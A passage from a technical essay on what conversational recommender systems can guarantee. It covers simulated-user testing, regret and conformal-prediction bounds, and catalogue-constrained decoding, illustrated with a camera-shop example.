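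The simulator's errors were also larger for the group that the agent served less well. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged over difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

Richer user profiles might help, but they need the same kind of check. *SimInter* (Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues, 2026) has one language model interview another that plays a ReDial user, then adds the answers to the user's profile. Human checkers found that the interviews at least partly supported 94.3% of the added claims. This shows that the profile matches the interview, but a language model gave the answers, and the real user might have answered differently.

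### What the shop can conclude from simulated dialogues

Simulated users are well suited to finding faults. If a simulated snorkeller says she needs a waterproof camera and the adviser recommends one that leaks, the shop has found a real fault, as long as a customer could have written the same messages. Her phrasing can be odd, and the shop doesn't need to know how common such customers are. It should still read the transcript, because the simulator may have contradicted itself or strayed from its goal.

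Comparing two versions of one adviser is riskier, but it can save a lot of human testing. The simulator's errors may largely cancel out if they affect both versions equally, but not if the versions differ in something the simulator gets wrong. For example, a new version that asks eight questions instead of three may look better in tests with a simulated customer who never loses patience. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could also use several simulators and keep at least one out of training.

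A failure rate for real customers needs much stronger assumptions. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probabilities that simulated and real customers give to any set of dialogues with the same adviser. Then

*p*_people ≤ *p*_sim + *d*,

where each *p* is a failure rate. A classifier that is right with probability *a* on an even mix of simulated and human dialogues shows that *d* is at least 2*a* − 1. At the 99% accuracy that Meshi and colleagues report, on a nearly even mix, *d* is about 0.98 or more. Even if the adviser never failed with simulated customers, the inequality would then allow it to fail with nearly all real ones.

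The real failure rate is unlikely to be that high, because much of the difference may be in wording that doesn't affect the adviser. But the shop would need conversations with real customers to show this. However many simulated dialogues the adviser completes without a failure, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for that simulator's customers. To claim a limit for its real customers, the shop needs dialogues with a random sample of them.

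## Mathematical bounds on questions, recommendations and errors

Counting failures in test dialogues gives an upper bound on how often a recommender fails, however it works inside. Researchers have also proved bounds on how many questions a recommender needs, how much value a customer loses through poor suggestions, and how often a set of guesses leaves out the right answer. Each proof makes its own assumptions about customers, and a shop can use the result only as far as those assumptions hold.

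### How many questions it takes

A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so singling out one of *n* items takes at least log₂ *n* questions in the worst case. Eight cameras therefore need at least three questions, and three are enough if each question splits the remaining cameras in half. Most catalogues don't divide so evenly. Suppose a shop has 300 products and each feature belongs to exactly three of them. A customer who keeps answering "no" rules out at most three products per question, so the dialogue may take 100 questions, although log₂ 300 is only about 8.2.

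*Conversational Recommendation: Theoretical Model and Complexity Analysis* (Di Noia, Donini and colleagues, 2022) studies how hard it is to find the best questions for a given catalogue. In its model, the system records which feature values and items the user wants and which they reject. It can ask for a value, ask the user to drop or change one, or recommend something. It may rank items by any method. The user has a set of ideal items, at least one of which is in the catalogue, and answers truthfully. The aim is to minimise the length of the longest possible dialogue.

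They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some strategy always finishes within *M* interactions. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time polynomial in the size of the catalogue, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof translates an older hard problem, finding the shallowest tree of yes/no tests that distinguishes a set of objects, into a catalogue where each feature belongs to exactly three items. Letting users change their minds doesn't help, because any successful dialogue with withdrawn answers has a version without them that is at least as short.

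The handwritten rule that EAR first learned to copy, which asks about the attribute with the highest entropy, is therefore only a rule of thumb. The proof also applies to a neural network that picks the next question, since it doesn't depend on how the strategy is stored. The problem is hard because the catalogue has gaps. If there is an item for every combination of features, as in the fully stocked camera shop, a program can find the best questions in polynomial time.

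A shop can guarantee a maximum number of questions even though finding the shortest question tree is hard, because it is easy to find the longest path through an existing tree. For example, the shop can promise at most 12 questions without knowing whether another tree would need only ten.

The model also shows when it is worth asking customers why they rejected an item. A catalogue with ten features, three values for each and one item for every combination of values has 59,049 items. If a customer rejects items without explanation, the system may have to propose all 59,049. If with each rejection the customer names a feature value they never want, 20 rejections are enough to leave a single item.

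Asking why a user rejected a recommendation helps much less when the items have few features with many values each. Di Noia and colleagues built one film catalogue with four features, such as director and writer, that had between 1,542 and 2,293 values each. Ruling out values one at a time could take 7,399 rejections, more than twice the 3,308 films in the collection they drew on. In simulated dialogues, asking for a reason helped only with a second catalogue, which had ten features with about 100 values or fewer each.

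The savings depend on the user giving reasons that hold for every item they apply to. If someone rejects a film "because it's horror", the system rules out every horror film, including any they would have loved. The results also don't cover whether the recommendation is any good, because the model assumes the user recognises and accepts an ideal item on seeing it.

### Total regret over many recommendations

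The regret of a recommendation is the value of the best available item to the user minus the value of the item recommended. Over *T* recommendations it adds up to

*R*(*T*) = Σ (**x**ₜ\*·**θ** − **x**ₜ·**θ**),

where **θ** is a list of *d* numbers that represents the user's tastes, **x**ₜ\* describes the best item available in round *t* and **x**ₜ the one recommended. The formula assumes that tastes stay fixed and that the user's reaction equals **x**ₜ·**θ** plus random noise.

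*Conversational Contextual Bandit* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) presents ConUCB, a bandit algorithm designed to keep this total low. Bandit algorithms balance choosing the option that looks best against trying options with little data. ConUCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each item's estimated value and recommends the item with the highest sum, so an article with an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.3 beats one with 0.6 and 0.1. It also occasionally asks the user a question such as "Are you interested in news about basketball?", because one answer gives information about many articles.

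Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that holds with a chosen probability and grows in proportion to

*d* √*T* log *T*.

The average regret per recommendation therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. They present the bound as smaller than that of LinUCB, an older algorithm that asks no questions. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) object in *Leveraging the Power of Conversations* that the two bounds have the same order. Both descriptions are fair, because the questions shrink one term of the formula, but another term still grows at the same rate as in LinUCB's bound and eventually dominates.

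The actual numbers are less encouraging than the rate of growth. With 50 taste dimensions, as in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one question for every ten recommendations, equal weight on the two kinds of feedback and 95% confidence, their full formula limits the total loss to about 13,400 after 1,000 recommendations. But if the vectors for items and tastes have length 1, as is usual in this work, each recommendation can lose at most 2, so the total can't exceed 2,000. The formula's limit first drops below 2 per recommendation after about 200,000 recommendations. Putting more weight on the answers to questions roughly halves that number at best.

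In simulations, ConUCB did far better than its worst case. Asking about 30 questions, concentrated early in 1,000 rounds, led to much lower regret than asking 100 spread evenly.

Liu and colleagues prove smaller bounds, which are proportional to √(*dT* log *T*) for two of their three algorithms. They also prove that no method that asks at most one question per recommendation can do better than √(*dT*) in general. One of the two algorithms, CLiME, asks questions when its estimate of some aspect of the user's taste is still uncertain. Its proof requires the evidence about each of the *d* dimensions to grow by at least *α* per round. Each recommendation or answer adds only one unit of evidence in total, so CLiME needs about *αd* − 1 questions per recommendation, or 24 when *α* = 0.5 and *d* = 50. With *α* = 1/50, about one question per recommendation is enough, but the bound again becomes informative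 only after roughly 200,000 recommendations. The simulation results were more favourable here too, with the number of questions growing only logarithmically and regret at least 14.6% lower than with the best earlier method.

Even a tight limit on total regret would allow some very bad recommendations. If 10,000 recommendations have a total regret of 200, the average is 0.02, but 100 of them may have been the worst possible. The uncertainty bonus makes bad recommendations more likely early, because it favours items the algorithm has little data about. A dull article wastes a few seconds of a news reader's time, but a bank that recommended an unsuitable fund to learn about a client's tastes would breach its duty to that client, even if it advised everyone well later.

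The bound also assumes that the same person keeps coming back. That suits a news app, but most people who buy a camera won't need another camera recommendation for years.

### The most one customer can lose

Minimax regret limits the loss on a single recommendation. The system keeps the set *W* of all preference weights that are consistent with the customer's answers so far. *RIGA* (2023) sets out the definitions, which for a score *v* with weights *w* amount to

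PMR(*x*, *x*′) = max over *w* in *W* of [*v*(*x*′; *w*) − *v*(*x*; *w*)],

MR(*x*) = max over *x*′ of PMR(*x*, *x*′),

MMR = min over *x* of MR(*x*).

The first line is the most the customer could lose by getting *x* instead of *x*′. The second is the most she could lose by getting *x* instead of anything else in the catalogue, and the third is this maximum loss for the safest recommendation.

Suppose the camera shop has only two waterproof cameras left, the ones that ADVISOR SUITE's method ranked earlier. The zoom camera scores 5 for economy and 7 for mobile use, and the viewfinder camera scores 8 and 4. If economy has weight *w* and mobile use 1 − *w*, their totals are 7 − 2*w* and 4 + 4*w*. The most the snorkeller can lose depends on what the adviser has learned about *w*:

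| Weight of economy | Largest loss with the zoom camera | Largest loss with the viewfinder camera |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 3 | 3 |
| At least 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| At least 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

To get from the first row to the second, the adviser could ask whether she would prefer the viewfinder camera to an imaginary one that scores 5 and 6. A "yes" means *w* is at least 0.4. The adviser can then recommend the viewfinder camera if the shop accepts a loss of up to 1 point, but has to ask another question if it accepts none. When the minimax regret reaches zero, the recommendation is the best in the catalogue for every weight that remains possible.

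*Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016) cites 2009 work by Viappiani and Boutilier that brought this approach to conversational recommenders and extended it to sets of suggestions. If the adviser shows the snorkeller both cameras and she picks the better one for her, she loses nothing. The suggestion also serves as a question, because her choice reveals whether *w* is above or below 0.5.

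*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) explains that the method lets the adviser calculate, after each answer, how much the shopper might still lose (her regret), but sets no advance limit on the number of questions. A small regret for one catalogue doesn't generally carry over to another, so the shop has to recalculate it when new cameras arrive.

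Choosing the questions is also hard. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that even evaluating a planned set of questions by worst-case regret is NP-hard with only two items to recommend. Practical systems use shortcuts, such as the one in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), which compares the current recommendation with its strongest rival and asks about the number that could most reduce the regret between them. This method needed few questions in several fields.

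Minimax regret gives a hard guarantee for each customer, provided the scores are right and she answers accurately. If she misunderstood the comparison and her real weight for economy is 0.2, the viewfinder camera is 1.8 points worse for her than the best choice, three times the limit. The formula also can't show whether the expert was right to give that camera 8 for economy.

### Sets that contain the right answer

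Both regret methods assume a formula for what people like. Conformal prediction needs no such formula. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that answer.
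2. Take *n* calibration cases that the model has never seen, and calculate the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort these scores from low to high and use the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold *q*, where *α* is the allowed error rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case *X*, return the set *C*(*X*) of all answers with a score of at most *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowed error of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The right answer *Y* to a new case then satisfies

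P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*.

The proof relies on exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. If no scores are tied, the probability that the set contains the right answer is also at most 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), here 91%.

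The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets become too large to be useful. If the scores were random, the system would have to return about 90% of all possible answers. Lower error rates also require more data. The position in step 3 must not exceed *n*, so the system needs at least nine calibration cases for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 199 for 0.5%.

### Asking when more than one intent is possible

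Suppose a customer types "no zoom?" to the camera adviser. The intent classifier assigns a 55% probability that she is asking whether the camera lacks a zoom and a 40% probability that she wants a camera without one. If the threshold is 0.7, every intent with a probability of at least 30% stays in the set. Both intents qualify, so the adviser should ask which she means.

den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, built a system that works this way. If the set contains one intent, the dialogue continues. If it contains a few, a language model writes a clarifying question from them. If it contains more than a set limit, usually seven, the system asks the customer to rephrase or hands over to a person. These are three of the datasets they tested it on:

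| Dataset | Intents | Target coverage | Achieved | Only one intent left | Average options in a question | Too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C150, mixed topics | 150 | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| B77, banking | 77 | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Dutch banking messages from industry | 61 | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The system needed few questions on C150, but it could continue without asking a question for only a quarter of the real banking messages. The achieved coverage excludes messages the system rejected as too ambiguous.

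The formula applies to all messages together, not specifically to those the system acts on without asking. In the Dutch data, 9% of the accepted messages had sets that lacked the right intent. If all of these were among the 25% with only one intent left, the system would have misread 36% of the messages it acted on directly. The real share is probably much lower, because a single intent usually means the classifier was confident, but the formula doesn't rule out 36%.

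The guarantee also requires the customer's intent to be on the list. If someone wants to report a death and the bank's system has no such intent, no set can include it. The guarantee doesn't cover the wording of the question either. The language model could leave out one of the intents, and den Hengst and colleagues didn't test the quality of its questions thoroughly.

### Limiting the share of bad recommendations

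*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) applies a related method to lists of items. An item counts as good if it belongs among the top *m* for the query, such as the best 20%. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of a list's items that aren't good.

Their program ranks items by how often a model expects each to beat the others. It starts with a cut-off so strict that hardly anything gets onto the list, then relaxes it step by step. At each step it calculates the average share of bad items across *n* calibration queries and checks that

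average + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*) < *α*.

It keeps the last cut-off that passes. The result is the guarantee

P(FDR > *α*) < *δ*,

where *δ* is the risk that the calibration queries were unrepresentative by chance. With 1,000 queries and *δ* = 10%, the added margin is 3.4 percentage points, so a promise of at most 10% bad items requires an observed average below 6.6%. With 100 queries the margin is 10.7 points, and no cut-off would pass even if every recommended item were good.

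The method also lets a shop pursue a second goal, such as variety. Angelopoulos and colleagues remove similar items from each list, then calibrate the shortened lists so that the guarantee still holds.

The tests of the method used two collections of search queries and no dialogue. The guarantee has weaknesses that would matter in a dialogue. An empty list contains no bad items, so a system that never recommends anything satisfies the guarantee. The limit applies to the average false discovery rate over queries, so if nine customers get perfect lists and the tenth gets only bad items, the rate is still 10%. If nothing in the catalogue suits a customer, the top 20% still counts as good.

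### Who gets the errors

Conformal coverage is also an average. Suppose 90% of the camera shop's customers write in their first language, and the adviser's sets contain their intent 95% of the time. The other 10% write in a second language, and the sets contain their intent only 45% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised.

It would be better to promise 90% coverage to each customer, but *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is impossible without further assumptions about the data. The shop can make the promise to a group, such as second-language customers, by calibrating separately for them, if it can identify them and has enough of their messages. If it doesn't know the groups, it could raise overall coverage to 99%. Misses would then make up at most 1% of all cases, and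 so at most 10% of the cases in any group that accounts for a tenth of customers. However, everyone would get larger sets and more clarifying questions.

### From one message to a whole dialogue

The turns of a dialogue are not exchangeable. "Yes, but cheaper" makes sense as a reply to a suggestion but not as an opening message, and what a customer writes in the fifth turn depends on what the adviser said in the fourth. A threshold calibrated on messages pooled from all turns therefore carries no guarantee for any particular turn.

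One solution is to calibrate each turn separately and add up the error rates using the union bound, as with the separate stages of a recommender. For 95% coverage of a ten-turn dialogue, each turn is then allowed an error rate of 0.5%. That takes at least 199 calibration dialogues, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the largest score among them, so one highly unusual message could make every set very large. Larger sets also lead to more clarifying questions, which lengthen dialogues and so reduce the error allowed per turn.

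Alternatively, the shop can treat each dialogue as one case, since dialogues with different customers may well be exchangeable. It records the worst score in each of 99 dialogues and uses the 90th smallest as its threshold. A new dialogue then has a 90% chance that every one of its sets contains the right intent. This guarantee holds only if the adviser behaves as it did during calibration. If the new threshold makes it ask different questions, customers will write different replies and the old scores no longer apply.

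A coverage guarantee may not hold if the recommender decides when to stop as it goes. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to debates between language models, notes that its guarantee holds for any single round chosen in advance. A camera adviser that keeps asking until one camera remains instead chooses when to stop by looking at the set of remaining cameras. If each of ten turns has 95% coverage but the misses affect different customers, up to half of all customers could have a miss at some turn. The adviser might stop at those turns, because wrongly removing the right camera also shrinks the set.

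*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MiCP, which divides the allowed error among the turns and gives each turn its own threshold for stopping. At every turn, the language model writes 15 answers, and the method stops early if they agree closely enough. If it reaches the last turn, it adds "Can't Answer" to its set of answers. MiCP guarantees that, with the chosen probability, the set contains the right answer if the model ever produced it, and "Can't Answer" if it didn't.

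In tests on five collections of factual questions, with a maximum of three turns, MiCP's coverage met the target in nearly all cases. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, it used an average of 1.8 turns on the easiest collection to judge and 2.5 to 2.7 on the others. Its answer sets were often large, averaging about six answers on one collection and 43 on another. A customer recommended 43 cameras would still have to do most of the choosing. The extra turns were searches of Wikipedia, so the tests included no user whose replies could change in response to the system.

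Online conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability altogether. It adjusts the threshold after every case:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + *η*(*e*ₜ − *α*),

where *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and *η* sets the size of the steps. With *α* = 10%, a miss raises the threshold nine times as far as a hit lowers it, so the two balance when one case in ten is a miss. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't drift far outside that range, and the overall miss rate after *T* cases differs from *α* by at most (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*). With *η* = 0.05 and 1,000 cases, it must be between 7.9% and 12.1%, whatever the customers do.

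Achieving the target coverage is different from having low regret, although the same kind of algorithm can do both. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that when the data can change in any way, thresholds with low regret don't necessarily achieve the target coverage.

The online guarantee is again an average, so most of the misses could still fall on one group, such as customers who write in a second language. The method also needs feedback after each case on whether the set contained the right answer. A shop can get this when a customer picks an option from a clarifying question or corrects the adviser, but a bank may not find out for years whether a fund suited the client who bought it.

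## Restricting what the system is able to say

A designer can make particular errors impossible, whatever the model has learned, by removing the outputs that contain them, whereas a bound on errors still allows some. Jannach and Chen list restrictions of growing strength: rules on the grammar of replies, a fixed set of intents and moves, and replies built only from checked templates. The drawback they see is that such restrictions bring back knowledge that people have to model and maintain. The amount of this work varies a great deal, because some restrictions need only data that the shop already has.

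### A fixed format

In grammar-constrained decoding, a program steps in before a language model chooses each token. It works out which tokens could continue the text without breaking a given format, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, this requires no change to the model or the prompt. If the permitted tokens had a total probability of *α*, each of them ends up with

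*P*′(*v*) = *P*(*v*) / *α*.

The camera shop could use this to turn customers' messages into records with three fields, each set to yes, no or unknown. Only 27 texts fit that format, one for each dialogue state, so the dialogue policy is guaranteed to receive a record it can read unless the model hits a length limit partway through.

But the guarantee covers only the form of the record, so the model can still write "waterproof: no" for the snorkeller. It also has to record "a zoom, but only if it isn't heavy" as yes, no or unknown. A fourth value, "unclear", would let the adviser ask what the customer meant, but it would raise the number of possible records from 27 to 64.

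According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the restriction can also make the model's choices worse when the permitted tokens were unlikely to begin with. For example, a model that would normally start with "The answer is" gives a very low probability to the opening bracket of a structured record. If the permitted tokens have a total probability *α* of 1%, dividing by *α* makes each of them 100 times as likely, including poor ones. The distortion at each step is −log *α*, and it adds up over the text. Describing the format in the prompt should help, because it makes the permitted tokens more likely before the program removes the rest.

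### Names from the catalogue

The same technique can stop the system from recommending products that do not exist. The program stores the catalogue as a prefix tree, in which names that begin the same way share a branch until they differ.

Suppose the camera shop has three cameras left, the Reef One, the Reef Zoom and the Summit Zoom, and each word is one token. The program uses a special marker to detect the start of a product name. The model can then write only "Reef" or "Summit". After "Reef" it can write "One" or "Zoom", and after "Summit" only "Zoom". It can't recommend a "Summit One", which never existed, or the Summit Pro, which has sold out.

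It can still recommend the wrong camera. Both Reefs are waterproof and the Summit Zoom isn't. Suppose the model learned about cameras when the Summit Pro, which was waterproof, was still on sale. These are the chances that the snorkeller gets each camera:

| Camera | No restriction | Prefix tree | Discarding unlisted names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit Pro (sold out) | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Summit Zoom (not waterproof) | 5% | 60% | 11% |
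| Reef Zoom | 30% | 30% | 67% |
| Reef One | 10% | 10% | 22% |

With the tree, the least likely camera becomes the most likely. The word "Summit" has a probability of 60%, almost all of it because of the Summit Pro. Once the model has written "Summit", only "Zoom" can follow, and it can't go back to "Reef". *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. For two permitted outputs *s* and *t*,

*P*′(*s*) / *P*′(*t*) = [*P*(*s*) / *P*(*t*)] × [∏ *α*(*t*) / ∏ *α*(*s*)],

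where each product runs over the steps of that output. The Summit Zoom starts out one sixth as likely as the Reef Zoom. Its second step has an *α* of 5/60, or 1/12, while all the other steps have an *α* of 1, so it ends up twice as likely.

A better model wouldn't remove this problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, study an ideal model that knows exactly how relevant every possible document is. If each document has a probability *p* of being in the catalogue, they prove that for a large vocabulary the error in the first token's probabilities is at least about

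0.05 *A* / *p*,

where *A* measures how far relevance is concentrated in a few documents. The gap disappears if engineers train the model on the same catalogue that later restricts it, but a shop's stock usually changes faster than the shop can retrain.

The last column of the table shows an alternative, letting the model write whole names and discarding any that the shop doesn't sell. This keeps the proportions between the listed cameras and takes 2.2 attempts on average here. But with a less familiar catalogue, the model may use up its computing budget on unavailable items, as Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vectorizing the Trie*.

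Another option is beam search, which keeps several unfinished names and compares their original probabilities. It would keep both "Reef" and "Summit" and then choose the Reef Zoom, at 30%, over the Summit Zoom, at 5%. But Wu and colleagues prove that beam search can find the best item and still miss many other good ones, which matters to a shop that shows ten suggestions.

### What the tree costs in practice

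In recent tests, quality usually fell only slightly, and sometimes it rose. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, trained a small Llama model to recommend films and then added a prefix tree without changing the model. Unlisted films fell from 2.08% of recommendations to zero, while the hit rate for lists of ten fell slightly, from 7.47% to 7.43%.

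The tree didn't control anything else about the lists. The share of repeated films rose from 3.1% to 4.9%, and hardly any list contained exactly ten films, with or without the tree. When the researchers also trained the model under the tree's restrictions, every list had ten entries and the hit rate rose to 9.9%, but 10.6% of the entries were repeats.

Repeats are easy to prevent with another rule. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, count how often each branch of the tree has been used and close it when no new items are left. They compared a trained model with and without the tree on three catalogues:

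| Catalogue | Unlisted items without the tree | Hit rate without the tree | Hit rate with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam games | 1.8% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Amazon films and TV | 17.5% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Amazon toys | 35.9% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The tree removed all unlisted items and repeats. Part of the gain probably comes from the places this freed on the list, since more than a third of the toy recommendations had been repeats and about as many had been unlisted.

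The way a shop writes its product names also matters. Goksu and colleagues trained a model once on each of two title formats and got a hit rate of 10.7% with titles like "The Matrix (1999)" and 12.5% with "Matrix, The (1999)". In the first format, 18.4% of the catalogue begins with the same token. The shape of the tree may explain the difference, but the new format also changed the text the model learned from, and each result comes from a single training run. *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) varied the tree more directly and found that accuracy fell on all three datasets when each branching point had more branches.

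Liao and colleagues built a tree of a million names in 30 seconds, and using it slowed their model's writing by about 5%. The slowdown can be much larger in a very fast system. At YouTube, where each step has to take less than about 10 milliseconds, Su and colleagues found that an ordinary prefix tree doubled the running time. They rearranged the tree into a table that suits the chips running the model, which cut the extra time to 0.25%, and used the table to restrict recommendations to 20 million recent videos.

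### Where the catalogue guarantee ends

The tree constrains only the text between the markers that open and close a product name. The rest of the reply is free text, so the model can recommend the Reef Zoom correctly and then add that the Summit Pro is even better, or that the Reef works at a depth of forty metres.

A model can also leave out the marker. Liao and colleagues tested a version that was only prompted to write the marker before each item, and between 2.6% and 11.9% of its recommendations were still unlisted. In a separate multi-turn test, it wrote the right number of markers in only 40% to 72% of its recommendation replies, while the version trained to use them always did. A hard guarantee has to depend on something the shop's own software controls, such as showing a "buy" button only for names written between markers.

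Su and colleagues describe restricting the tree further, to catalogue items that are in stock, available in a region or in a particular category. The camera shop could build a new tree for each customer from the products that pass its filter rules. The snorkeller's tree would contain only the two Reefs, so if the product data are right, the model couldn't recommend a camera that breaches a recorded requirement. If no product passes, the tree is empty and the program needs a separate reply.

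The tree also has to be up to date. *Omni-SID* (2026) requires it to contain only items available at the time of the recommendation, which may mean building several trees for different periods.

But a shorter list can exclude the right answer. *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,025 ReDial conversations, telling them to recommend only from a shortlist of 250 films for each conversation. The shortlists, chosen by similarity to films the person liked, contained 28.8% of the films that people had accepted in the original conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for accepted films near the top of the ranking. A perfect ranking of the shortlists would have scored only 0.317.

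A shortlist of 250 films based on other people's tastes contained 48.6% of the accepted films and raised the model's score to 0.228. With all 6,924 titles in the prompt, the model scored 0.264. With no list, it scored 0.293, but the scoring then gave credit for any film in the catalogue, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the shortlist. The restriction was only an instruction, which the model could have ignored. A prefix tree built from the 250 films would enforce it, but would also make it impossible to recommend the accepted films missing from the shortlist.

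### Permitted moves

A program can restrict the dialogue policy's choice of move in the same way as a model's choice of token. Williams, in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (2008), wanted learned telephone systems to obey business rules, such as never printing a ticket before asking where the traveller is leaving from. In this design, a hand-written controller nominates the permitted moves and the learned policy picks the best of them:

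*a*\* = the move *a* in *G*(*n*) with the highest *Q*(*b*, *a*).

Here *G*(*n*) is the set of moves the controller permits in dialogue state *n*, and *Q* is the expected total reward, as in UNICORN, but for a belief *b* instead of a known state.

Williams tried this on a system at the telecoms company AT&T that connects callers to any of 50,000 employees. Under the restrictions, it had to start by asking for a name and try to confirm the person before transferring a call. In simulated calls, the restricted policy eventually completed about as many calls as an unrestricted one, and both did better than the hand-written system. The restricted policy reached that level with far fewer training dialogues, and its results varied less between training runs. Williams trained and tested the policies in the same simulation, so the comparison may not hold for real callers.

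In the camera shop, a penalty of 4.5 per question led the learned policy to recommend a random camera to anyone who had only said hello. A rule against recommending anything before the customer has stated a preference would stop this. The policy would then ask all three questions, and its expected reward would fall from −2.25 to −3.5. If the owner still prefers the restricted policy, the rewards don't reflect what the owner wants.

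Such a rule holds in every dialogue, however badly the policy is trained, and the shop can check it without looking inside the policy. The shop also has to check that the rule leaves at least one permitted move in every state. Like any guarantee about the policy, the rule covers only what the system has recorded.

In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) combined such rules with a neural network that reads the conversation and chooses among reply templates. For a restaurant service, they wrote if-then rules that, for example, let the system offer a restaurant only after the database had returned results and stopped it from asking for something the customer had already said. The rules and the code that tracked customers' answers took about 250 lines in total.

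On artificial dialogues, the network chose every reply correctly with or without the rules, but needed fewer training dialogues with them. On dialogues with real people, its choices matched the recorded system's reply in 53.1% of turns with the rules and 54.0% without. The test counted only exact matches, and other replies may have been just as good, so the small drop doesn't show that the rules made its replies worse.

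The same researchers wrote no such rules for two customer support services, because any question could sensibly follow any other. Restrictions on moves help only when some order of steps is clearly wrong. A recommender should not suggest a camera again after the customer has rejected it, but whether it asks about the viewfinder or the zoom first is a matter of taste.

### Sentences that someone has checked

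A stricter system writes only from approved templates with blanks for names and facts. If the template is "The [camera] works down to [depth] metres" and the system fills both blanks from the product database, it can't claim a depth that the database doesn't contain. If the entry is missing, it can't use the template.

People can write the stock of replies, or a program can take it from recorded conversations. Manzoor and Jannach (2021), in *Generation-based vs. Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation*, built a film recommender that takes its replies from ReDial. It compares the seeker's latest message with all the seekers' messages in the training data, finds the five most similar, and retrieves the human recommenders' replies to them. If at least two of those replies mention a film, it uses the shortest one that does. Otherwise it uses a reply without a film from the best-matching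 conversation. A separate component then chooses a film, puts its title into the sentence and corrects any mention of genre or actors.

They compared this system with DeepCRS and KBRD. They excluded 27 inattentive people, leaving 60 participants, who rated the replies in 540 situations on the five-point scale used in the study of the rule-based system. DeepCRS averaged 3.13, KBRD 3.46 and the retrieval system 3.71, and all the differences were statistically significant.

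The retrieval system still did poorly, as did the other two, in the 25 situations where the seeker asked for an explanation or a fact about a film, such as who was in it. The retrieval system often answered with another recommendation, which participants tended to rate a 3.

*Revisiting Retrieval-based Approaches for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Manzoor and Jannach, 2022) describes an improved version that considers several recent messages instead of one. In a study with 90 participants, this version beat KBRD and a newer neural system, KGSF. All the competing systems in these studies date from 2020 or earlier, so the results don't show that people would prefer retrieved sentences to those written by a current language model.

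Retrieved sentences may not have been checked either. Crowd workers wrote the ReDial replies, and nobody approved them for use by a business. If half of the collection's 182,150 messages came from recommenders and a checker spent ten seconds on each of those, the job would take about 250 hours. A shop could check a smaller set faster, but the system would then have fewer replies to choose from.

Checking sentences in advance doesn't ensure that they fit the conversation. DeepCRS took nearly all its sentences from human conversations, and many still made no sense in context. For example, "You'll love it, it's great for kids" is an acceptable sentence, but not as a recommendation for a horror film. A stock of approved sentences can guarantee that the recommender never insults a customer or promises a refund, but not that it picks the right sentence.

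### A language model in front of a rule-based engine

In the strictest design, the learned part makes no decisions. A language model turns the customer's words into a record, a hand-written engine decides what to ask or recommend, and the language model puts that decision into words but can't change it. Liao and colleagues mention two looser designs from 2023, in which a language model talks to the user and calls a conventional recommender to find items, but still controls the process.

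If the snorkeller writes that her camera "has to survive being underwater", the model produces the record "waterproof: yes, zoom: unknown, viewfinder: unknown". The engine looks up this record and selects the question about zoom. The earlier check of all 27 answer sets also applies here, because the engine receives the same kind of record as it would from a web form.

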